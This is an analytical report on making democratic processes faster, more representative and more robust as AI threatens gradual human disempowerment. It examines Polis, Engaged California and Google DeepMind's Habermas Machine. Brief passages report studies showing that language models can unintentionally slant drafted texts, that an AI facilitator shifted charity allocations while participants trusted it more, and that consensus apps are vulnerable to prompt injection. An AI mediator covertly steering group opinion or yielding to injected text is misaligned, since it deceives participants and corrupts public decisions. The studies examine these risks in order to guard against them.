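# Faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes for a world changed by AI

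## Why gradual disempowerment calls for better democratic processes

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in work, culture and government, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen and could become practically irreversible. Their proposed remedies include "faster, more representative, and more robust democratic processes". People have been trying to build such processes for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Some run online consultations open to anyone, others convene assemblies of citizens chosen by lottery, and a few have recently trained AI systems to draft statements that a divided group can accept.

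### Why governments serve their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large systems working for them. People exert explicit influence by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence because the system cannot run without them. A government needs citizens to pay tax on their wages, staff its hospitals and tax offices, serve in its army, and mostly obey the law without constant policing. If it neglects schools and clinics, it will have less to tax some years later. Officials who dislike an order can refuse it, leak it or delay it. Nobody designed this dependence on people as a democratic safeguard, and to some extent it restrains dictators too.

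AI could remove this second kind of influence. Suppose AI systems do most of the work, the companies that own them pay most of the tax, and similar systems handle benefit claims and policing. A government would then lose little by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing what their people earn, and which tend to be less accountable to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token (the unit of text in which companies bill for it), makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. For Saudi Arabia, at least, that is wrong. The monarchy has spent oil money on its subjects for decades, but they cannot vote it out. This makes Saudi Arabia a better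 warning than the poverty claim does, because people there can live comfortably and still have no power over the state that supports them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how voters could lose influence over government decisions even while elections continue. In their scenario, ministers rely on AI to draft laws and plan budgets because those who refuse get slower and worse results. Laws become too complex for legislators to follow, let alone voters. AI also shapes much of what voters read and watch, and companies that own it turn their economic power into political power. Losses of human influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other, which is why they fear that people could not undo them.

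### What the three adjectives could mean

Kulveit and colleagues give democratic processes only one line in their list of remedies, and they don't define "faster", "more representative" or "more robust". The working definitions below are this report's interpretation of that line.

Speed means how quickly a process gets from a question arising to a binding decision, such as a statute, rule or budget. A consultation is slow if it gathers 10,000 opinions over a weekend but the government then takes three years to respond.

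Representation means that both the participants and the results mirror the population, minorities included. Even a perfectly drawn sample may still produce a report that leaves out what a tenth of its members said. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives a plausible hypothetical in which ten thousand people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary then folds their concern into a heading like "community impact" or drops it altogether.

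Robustness, the broadest of the three goals, means withstanding fake participants, manipulation, faulty AI summaries and officials who ignore the result. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, illustrates the first two dangers with a scenario in which campaigners use AI to get an initiative onto the ballot in days instead of years, then fill thousands of online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who argue in flawless local dialect. Weinberg reports that current summary tools tend to make participants sound more united than they were. Most public bodies cannot check the summaries, because they lack the technical staff and routinely waive their rights to audit the vendor's system. Officials can ignore the result with or without AI, and this can make an otherwise good process useless.

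The three aims also conflict with one another. Weinberg imagines a government that meets a deadline by running 50,000 responses through an AI pipeline in 48 hours. It gets a tidy report, but nobody has had time to understand anyone else's reasons.

### Would better procedures be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that tying government more closely to public opinion protects people only while that opinion is really their own. If AI-made news, entertainment and companionship had shifted culture in ways that harm people, direct democracy might turn that shift directly into law. They also warn that fixing one system can move the burden to another. For instance, if a state is strong enough to redistribute the profits of AI companies, citizens come to depend on it for their income, which is fine as long as they control it.

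A more basic problem is that votes, consultations and assemblies are all forms of explicit influence, while AI threatens to first take away the implicit influence citizens have because governments need their labour. Better procedures cannot restore that need. If politicians have respected votes partly because they also needed the voters, then even a flawless citizens' assembly in a fully automated economy can do little more than make requests. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a post on what automation could do to democracy, makes a similar point about civil society, the rule of law and strong political parties, which scholars have called democracy's "protective belt". They do protect democracy, but how well they work depends on who holds the underlying power.

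*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a harsher version of this argument. It calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to check AI companies, or AI itself, because fair elections and a free press have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and power. On this view, democratic control does nothing to reverse the unequal effects of private power. That goes too far, because elected legislatures passed the taxes and benefits that make incomes a good deal more equal in most rich democracies. But they did so when workers could strike and armies needed conscripts, so the record doesn't show how much the vote would have achieved by itself. Nobody has measured this, although the disagreement depends on it.

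The best reply is to grant the objection and argue for acting sooner. Citizens still have leverage now, and they could use it to secure rules that bind later governments, such as a guaranteed share of the revenue from AI or a ban on handing certain decisions to machines. The token-tax paper argues similarly that governments should pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a large influx of revenue that does not come from wages. But Norwegians kept working and paying income tax, so Norway is only a partial test. The rules would also bind later governments only if somebody could still enforce them after citizens had lost their leverage.

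If this reply is right, speed is especially important, because a government may no longer have to care what its citizens want by the time a ten-year process produces a binding rule.

Some critics doubt that people would let things get that far. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. The scenarios also follow much the same course everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already govern AI quite differently. Anger over lost jobs could grow into a movement or open conflict strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

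This criticism of the forecast is fair, and it makes a single worldwide slide look less likely. It is a weaker answer to the worry that people will lose their leverage. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites (English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812) and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed scripts, which is the kind of implicit influence that people are in danger of losing. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

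### Deliberation and Fishkin's trilemma

Most proposals for better processes rest on deliberation, which means weighing a question by exchanging reasons and information before deciding, rather than counting the opinions people already hold. James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, adds in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025) that participants should meet as moral equals and stay open to changing their minds.

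A whole country cannot meet in one room, so organisers often use sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery. They usually adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen this way that learns about a public question, deliberates and makes recommendations. A deliberative poll, Fishkin's method, surveys a random sample before and after a short deliberation to measure how opinions change. CASBS's *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, a page from a Stanford research centre about Fishkin's book of that name, reports 150 such polls around the world.

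Deliberation can change people's views substantially. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering a switch from pay-as-you-go state pensions to individual investment funds. In a deliberative poll on the plan, support among the sample fell from 69% to 29% after a long weekend of balanced briefings and small-group discussion. According to Fishkin, people turned against the plan once they understood that they would carry the investment risk themselves.

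The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such groups the power to decide, because other citizens would have to defer blindly to people who changed their minds in discussions those citizens took no part in. Fishkin answers that the deference need not be blind, since organisers can publish the reasons for the change. He also thinks the alternative, a government that follows polls of people who have barely considered the question, is worse. His argument is stronger for letting groups chosen by lottery advise than for letting them decide, because someone who reads the reasons and still disagrees has had no say in the decision.

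Fishkin calls the underlying difficulty the trilemma of democratic reform. Institutions that secure any two of mass participation, political equality (everyone's view counts the same) and deliberation tend to lose the third. A national election has participation and equality, but one voter among millions has little reason to study the issues. Open public meetings can offer serious discussion to anyone who comes, but the people who attend are not typical of those who don't. Sortition gives equality and deliberation to a few hundred people and leaves out almost everyone else.

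In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to have all three. The state would pay every citizen who wished to take part to spend a national holiday, Deliberation Day, at a local gathering of about 500 people, split into groups of about a dozen. Critics called it utopian because of the cost. Fishkin has since suggested holding the groups online with an automated moderator, which is one way AI could help. Polis (a platform for large online consultations), the Habermas Machine (an AI mediator for small groups) and Taiwan's 2024 assembly of randomly selected citizens all try to ease the trilemma.

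### Eleven years to change one algorithm

Slowness may be the most practical objection to careful public deliberation, though the trilemma does not include time. A case from American medicine shows how slow deliberation can be even when the organisers take it seriously.

In the United States an algorithm matches kidneys from dead donors to waiting patients. In 2003 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which is responsible for the rules, ordered a full review. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* lists public hearings, forums in Dallas in 2007 and St Louis in 2009, and a concept document in 2011, all before a formal proposal in September 2012. The committee ran more than 50 simulations during the review. OPTN approved the new rules in June 2013, and the new algorithm took effect on 4 December 2014.

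The committee used some of that time to improve the design. The first version would have sent each kidney where it added the most years of life. As the researcher David Robinson recounted in a talk at the institute Data & Society, a 54-year-old traffic engineer named Clive Grawe objected in Dallas. Grawe had an inherited kidney disease and had looked after himself, so he would need a transplant later than others with the condition, and the rule would put him at a disadvantage for that. In a simulation, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties tripled, while the share going to those over 50 fell by about half. The committee dropped that design. It later dropped a second one, which matched donors and patients by age, when critics warned that it broke age discrimination law. According to Robinson, the racial gap in the chance of getting a transplant narrowed greatly after the final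 version took effect.

The delay also harmed patients. OPTN estimated that the new rules would add 8,380 years of life annually from the same supply of kidneys. At that rate, patients together lost thousands of years of life for every year of discussion, although the estimate is for the final design, which nobody had in 2003.

A lawsuit then brought change much faster. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a patient in New York who needed a lung, challenged the geographic zones within which hospitals first offered organs. A lung from a donor in nearby New Jersey could go to someone further away because a zone boundary lay between Holman and the donor. Robinson says that in less than a week the courts had forced the network to replace the zones with circles drawn around the donor's hospital. Holman had to persuade only one judge and did not have to represent anybody else. Participants in the ten-year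 kidney process had hardly discussed the zones, even though where patients lived affected their chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter.

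## Open online consultation: Polis in Kentucky and a state programme in California

The kidney committee spent years gathering opinions through hearings and forums. An open online consultation can gather thousands in a few weeks, because people can take part from home at any hour and software does much of the sorting. The best-known platform is Polis. It dates from 2012, and a non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project, maintains it. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted Polis nationally. People from the non-profit and from the AI company Anthropic helped write the paper. Anthropic has also used Polis to ask Americans what rules its AI model should follow.

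### How Polis finds agreement

An organiser poses an open question and usually writes a few "seed" statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements, and moderators remove abusive, irrelevant or repetitive ones. Participants cannot reply to a statement, but if they object to it they can vote against it or write a different one.

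The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of the table stays empty, since few people vote on everything, and Polis fills the gaps with the average vote on each statement. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. Polis uses the top two directions to draw a map on which people who voted alike appear close together.

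A second standard technique, K-means clustering, divides the map into opinion groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. None of these steps uses the wording of the statements. Small and colleagues explain that language software in 2012 could not handle nuance in short texts, and that simple methods gave results people could interpret.

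Polis then looks for statements that every opinion group tends to accept. It gives each statement a score called group-informed consensus:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, and $V_g$ is the number in that group who voted on it, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme value, so one agreement out of one vote gives 2/3 instead of 1. Polis multiplies the fractions together, so low agreement in one group can give a statement a low score even if every other group likes it.

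Suppose 120 people vote on two statements, and Polis has divided them into a group of 100 and a group of 20.

| Statement | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 2 | 81% | 96/102 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Y | 65 | 14 | 66% | 66/102 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

An ordinary poll would rank X first, but Polis ranks Y first because most people in both groups accept it. The 20 people in the small group have as much say over the ranking as the other 100, which is fair if they represent a real part of the population and unfair if they just happened to turn up. The formula gives the same result in both cases. It also protects only minorities that vote differently on enough statements to form a group. Residents who agree with the majority about everything except a road through their neighbourhood will be counted as part of a larger group.

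### A million votes in Warren County

Bowling Green, the main city of Warren County in Kentucky, first tried Polis in 2018, when national politics had divided the town. About 2,000 residents took part and agreed on several local matters, including traffic, development and internet access. Small and colleagues put participation at 3% of the city's 65,000 people, at least ten times what they consider typical. The true share was lower because the question covered the whole county.

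The county used Polis again in 2025, on a larger scale. It expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050, and its government wanted ideas for a 25-year plan. *We Asked. You answered*, the official results page of the "What Could BG Be?" consultation, reports that 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes and submitted about 4,000 ideas over 33 days in February and March. Roughly 5% of the county's population took part, a high share for a voluntary consultation on local planning.

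The average participant cast 131 votes, covering only about 3% of the ideas. If Polis had shown ideas at random, two typical participants would have had about four in common. That is very little evidence for deciding whether two people belong to the same opinion group, so there is some reason to doubt the map of a consultation this large. The estimates of support for individual ideas are more reliable, because the average idea received about 260 votes.

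Small and colleagues estimate that experts need dozens of hours to analyse even an ordinary Polis conversation. In Warren County, Sensemaker sorted the 4,000 ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and drafted summaries. Sensemaker is an open-source tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that runs on the language model Gemini. Small and colleagues had tried a similar analysis on the 2018 data with Anthropic's model Claude. Its topics matched those the researchers had found themselves, but they did not rigorously test whether repeated runs would produce the same topics.

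They consider sorting ideas by topic the safest use of language models in Polis, because a person can move a misfiled idea. They rank predicting how participants would vote on statements they have not seen among the riskiest. Organisers will be tempted to make such predictions when 97% of the table of votes is empty, but they would then be reporting opinions that nobody had expressed.

Nobody knows how well the 7,890 participants represented the county. The organisers stored no demographic data, so they cannot compare participants with the population by age, income or race. The opinion groups don't show who was missing either, because Polis forms them only from people who took part. People with spare time and an interest in local planning were presumably more likely to vote than young parents working night shifts, but there is no way to measure the difference.

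The volunteers responsible for turning the public's ideas into a plan had promised recommendations for late 2025, but presented them to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026, more than 13 months after voting closed. Warren County's *The BG 2050 Initiative* (2026) sets out nine priorities. Around 100 local leaders and other volunteers developed these in eight working groups, combining the public's ideas with their own.

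The plan only partly matches what residents asked for. It includes several of the seven matters that the results page listed as coming up often, including a developed riverfront, a children's museum, an indoor sports complex and a regionally owned grocery store. It does not mention two others, flooding and traffic on Scottsville Road, even though residents had already agreed about traffic in 2018. Its first three priorities are creating a common story to promote the region, attracting new kinds of talent and supporting start-ups. These may be good ideas, but the working groups included many business owners and chamber of commerce staff. The plan gives no vote totals for its recommendations, so a resident would have to search the published data to find out which ones had public support. It also sets no budget, and some of the riverfront work was already under way.

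### Engaged California

California's government runs its own programme, Engaged California, which began with survivors of the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles. Nearly 8,000 people had signed up by that July, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Residents left 1,289 comments, which policy and disaster specialists turned into 19 options with the help of generative AI. Participants then cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option, so only a small fraction of those who had signed up voted on a typical option.

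Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports average support of 92% for burying power lines and 87% for better water systems for firefighting. The published descriptions of these options do not mention cost. Burying lines can cost millions of dollars a mile, and few people who have just lost a home to fire would oppose better water systems. The state lists many actions as responses to the vote, but one is an order Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025, before the options existed. Any governor would have attempted some of the others, such as securing $3 billion in federal assistance and loans.

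*The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025) praises the pilot for being quick and civil but concludes that brief written exchanges generally cannot resolve difficult trade-offs. Weinberg also wants more representative recruitment and a clearer record of how officials used the results. These criticisms carry some extra weight because they come from a supporter of the project. Weinberg is a scholar at Carnegie California, which helps the state develop the programme.

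The first statewide consultation opened on 7 May 2026 and asked about AI and work. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and small groups then met online. The California Governor's Office had promised that the groups would reflect the state's workforce (*Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Organisers would choose members by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and volunteered (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*). Such a lottery can balance ages and occupations, but only among people who signed up.

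Engaged California's *What we heard* reports just over 2,700 participants in a state of about 39 million. That is roughly one person in 14,000, compared with one in 19 in Warren County.

The state published its findings on 13 October, five months after the launch. Although the consultation was about work, none of the three themes with the most support was about jobs. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists them as making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

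The findings have not yet affected policy. In May Newsom ordered state departments to use them "to the extent practicable", which leaves the departments to judge what is practicable. The October announcement mentions the report alongside several AI laws, but the best known of them, SB 53, dates from 2025. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide most of the response.

A new law at least keeps the programme going after that. Assembly bill AB 2103 had no registered opposition when it reached the Assembly floor, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026), and it became law on 19 September. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), the programme gains a permanent legal basis in January 2027, but the state has to run consultations only if the legislature funds them, another state body pays, or there is a state of emergency. Two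 legislative leaders and a member of the governor's cabinet can choose the topics, but citizens cannot. Outside donors may not choose topics or take part.

The law's most useful provision may be the requirement that the state record in annual reports whether it carried out earlier recommendations and whether they helped. The state has no duty to carry them out, but the reports will show when it has not.

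In a later article on AI and deliberation in general, Weinberg argues that the tools for large consultations already exist but public bodies lack the capacity to use them well. Both cases give this some support. Warren County collected a million votes in 33 days and then needed over a year to produce a plan. California's legislators gave a state office new duties on the understanding that it could absorb the cost. Weinberg recommends that governments hire people who can audit AI systems, fund open-source platforms, and reject any tool that loses minority views more often than human summarisers do.

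More staff would help a government that wants to listen but do little to change one that doesn't, and gradual disempowerment threatens governments' motive to listen more than their ability to. Weinberg also seems too confident about the tools, because no public consultation has a reliable and cheap way to tell whether its participants are real people.

### Fake participants and identity checks

Fake participation on a huge scale is older than modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. One college student had used automated software to submit 7.7 million of them.

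Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but language models can word each one differently. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks, the trick questions pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. It cost about five cents per survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few would have been enough because the polls were close. An open consultation accepts anyone, so it lacks even the limited control that pollsters have over whom they recruit.

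The way Polis protects minorities makes it particularly vulnerable to fake accounts. Suppose 20 fake accounts that all support X and oppose Y are added to the earlier example. If they vote differently enough from everyone else for Polis to place them in their own group, Y's score falls from 0.44 to 0.02, while X's falls only from 0.13 to 0.12, so X now ranks first. In an ordinary count, the same accounts would only have cut support for Y from 66% to 56%. An analyst might notice that the accounts all vote the same way, but an attacker could add some random variation to hide the pattern.

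The obvious defence is to check identities, but each way of doing so excludes somebody. Warren County collected no personal information, so residents did not have to worry about who might see their votes, but duplicates or outsiders among the 7,890 are hard to rule out. California asks participants to create a profile, which a bot can also do. Requiring a government document would stop most bots, but it would also deter people who distrust the state or fear deportation, and officials consulting on housing or policing need to hear from them. Posting a one-time code to every home could establish that someone lives in the county without recording a name, but it would miss people with no fixed address.

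In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a more private method called personhood credentials. A trusted body would check once that someone is a real person, and that person could then prove it to any website without revealing their name. This would limit each person to one account, but it would not stop a resident from handing the account to an AI agent and letting it vote 4,000 times.

### Finding agreement and reaching it

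*Computing consensus*, an article from August 2026, makes the more basic objection that Polis replaces reaching agreement with detecting it. In Fishkin's terms, Polis gains mass participation by giving up most of the deliberation. People vote alone on statements, usually in seconds, and nobody has to explain a vote or answer an objection. A high-scoring statement is one that people in every group were already willing to accept. It may be a good compromise or just too vague to offend anyone.

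Detecting agreement is still useful. In 2018 people in Bowling Green knew how bitterly they disagreed about national politics, and the vote showed them local problems that they could work on together. Anyone who sees a statement fail can also submit a milder version. But voting on statements works best where agreement already exists. Where it does not, as with a new housing estate that one neighbourhood needs and another dreads, people have to learn what the other side would give up, and they can learn little about that from a table of votes.

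Both programmes added discussion after the voting. In Warren County, around 100 local leaders and volunteers took part in it, while the other participants were finished once they had voted. California invited some of its respondents to talk in small groups, each with a facilitator. Doing the same for all 7,890 Warren County participants, with a dozen to a group, would have taken more than 650 groups.

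## An AI mediator for small groups: the Habermas Machine

A group looking for a compromise usually needs someone to listen to everyone and draft a proposal, and Warren County would have needed hundreds of such people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind trained to read each person's opinion and draft a statement the group might jointly endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

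### How the system drafts and chooses a statement

About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short opinion, typically around 65 words. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, then uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. A voting rule picks the winner from these predicted rankings.

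The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule determines the group's choice. Everyone then privately criticises the winning statement, the drafting model writes new candidates in response, and the group votes again. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose five people rank statements A, B and C like this:

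| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins even though only one person ranks it first. If people could name only their favourite, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would finish last.

Sometimes every statement loses to another one. Nine people might prefer A to B by 7 votes to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the lowest number of winning votes in any of its victories. A beats B with 7 votes and B beats C with 6, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back, so A wins. The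 method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

### The 2023 experiments

Of the 5,734 people in the United Kingdom who took part, 2,473 supplied training data and the rest were spread over several experiments. The best-known result, a comparison with human mediators, comes from 439 people. The researchers formed groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator, who received training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

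That is a modest advantage over amateurs. The AI's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, and length raised people's ratings, but people still endorsed the AI's statements more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The researchers put more weight on speed, since the system takes seconds and a person takes several minutes.

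The main experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, tested whether mediation left groups less divided. Each group's score was the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In the first of three batches, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

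Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups stayed as divided as before. But they could not reply to each other, so this comparison doesn't show whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when a human mediator's statement had won, so a good statement may help whether a person or the machine writes it.

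The researchers tested versions of the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election did most to win people's endorsement (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). An official who pastes opinions into a chatbot and asks for a compromise therefore skips the most useful step. The trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model given only instructions, but that comparison dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger.

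The criticism round helped too. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have valued it more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements that used those criticisms alongside statements that ignored them. People still preferred the statements that used their criticisms.

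Revision also gave minorities extra weight. The researchers used software to score how far each opinion and group statement agreed or disagreed with a proposal, then calculated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, presumably because the people who felt left out had objected. This measures only how far a statement leans towards each side, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. Participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

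Most of the earlier participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the researchers also ran a "virtual citizens' assembly" with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit, selected to match the UK population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and considered nine questions. Agreement rose about as much as it had with the earlier participants. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

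To test whether the AI had pushed people towards its own views, the researchers checked whether groups moved further when more of the statements leaned towards one side. They found no significant link, which is somewhat reassuring. But everyone in the assembly used the machine, so there was no comparison group to show how opinions would have moved without it.

### No conversation, no fact-checking and no decision

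Participants never spoke to each other, and no decision followed from the results. The system did not check facts, so misinformed opinions could produce a misinformed statement. The virtual assembly also left out the expert evidence that citizens' assemblies normally hear.

Tessler and colleagues reply that private mediation has advantages, because people may be franker when nobody is watching and the most confident speaker cannot dominate. In the 2026 analysis, they suggest adding expert evidence, or an AI assistant that answers questions from vetted sources. They accept that participants in private mediation lose a chance to build trust and empathy, and that nobody knows whether an agreement reached without them would last. They also leave open whether people would take part in good faith if real political interests were at stake.

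A different Google DeepMind experiment did involve real money. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. The groups talked by text for five minutes at a time, and in the larger of two studies they talked both with and without an AI facilitator. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having it, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive, although measures of who did the talking showed no improvement.

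Five minutes is very short, this facilitator joined a live chat instead of drafting statements for a vote, and the researchers had not planned the analysis that found the shifts. But participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI changed where the money went. Organisers therefore cannot rely on satisfaction surveys to check whether a mediator is neutral.

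Some philosophers object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around producing consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may work against the free exchange he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example by listing what members accept and where they still differ. That is possible, but the system picks the statement it predicts people will rank highest, which may be vaguer wording that everyone can accept rather than a frank account of the dispute.

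### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of about five people, a size at which a human mediator can still compete with the machine. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could read their own table's statement and see what happened to it at each level.

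This is easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions, but points can be lost at each level. If each of the three rounds of drafting kept four out of five minority points, only about half would survive. The researchers also warn that statements written to win endorsement from a very large group may be short and bland.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) offers evidence on larger groups. It introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote on ten questions. Another 4,500 people judged AI summaries of these opinions. The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgements and used it to compare summaries by 18 language models. The summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to work from.

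For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and asked the people who wrote them whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality, so the tariff gap is fairly large, and switching to a better model may not close it.

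The scores are rough because the scoring model agrees only moderately with human judges. Some people who thought they were in the minority had also written hesitant answers that are hard to summarise. But when the researchers used software to identify unusual opinions instead, most models represented those less well too.

None of these summaries went back to the people whose views they described. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities got more than their proportional weight only after they criticised a draft. A government that summarises thousands of comments in a single pass gives nobody the chance to do this. Adding a round of criticism would probably help minorities more than buying a newer model.

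Bias can also enter before anyone sees a draft. If the prediction model wrongly predicts how people who write in non-standard English would rank the statements, their votes in the simulated election will be wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which seems well worth doing.

The drafting model can add its own political slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that several families of language models unintentionally shift the political direction of texts when people ask for help drafting or improving them. Simple changes to the instructions can control this shift, which also makes it easy for whoever writes the instructions to add a slant on purpose. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* by Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy that Google built into the machine through choices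 such as its training data and voting rule. A public body that rents a mediator from an AI company takes on those choices, so it should at least be able to inspect and change them.

### Participants who exaggerate

The system assumes that people say what they really think. In the five-person example, the two people who like A best could pretend to like B least and rank the statements A, C, B. C would then beat B by 4 votes to 1, while B would still beat A and A would still beat C, both by 3 to 2. Under the Schulze method, A and C would tie. Some people would give up B, a compromise they could accept, for a chance at their favourite, even at the risk of getting the statement they like least.

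People don't submit rankings in the simulated election, but they could try the same trick in their written opinions. Someone who would settle for B could write that anything short of A would be a disaster, hoping the prediction model will rank B last for them. The Schulze method offers some protection because it counts only the order of preferences, not their strength, but it can't detect whether that order is sincere. Tessler and colleagues call for tests of how participants might learn to game the system. The 2023 experiments provide little evidence on this, since the participants had almost no reason to lie.

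A cruder tactic is to submit text meant to manipulate the language model. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) found that three small general-purpose models were widely vulnerable to such attacks, and that a set of defences cut the success rate to near zero in cases with a clear outcome. The study used opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments but did not test the machine itself.

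### Using AI before people talk

An AI system can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants read a short briefing on a policy, such as requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities: talking to a chatbot, writing answers to set questions, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot, which was instructed to stay neutral, asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Afterwards the groups discussed the policy by text with no AI present.

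The chatbot groups had better discussions than the video groups. The effect size (d) was 0.31 standard deviations, so about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The advantage over written reflection was similar, at 0.27. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement over the video. The benefit was concentrated in the groups that most need help, those whose members disagreed at the start, where it reached 0.38 compared with the video.

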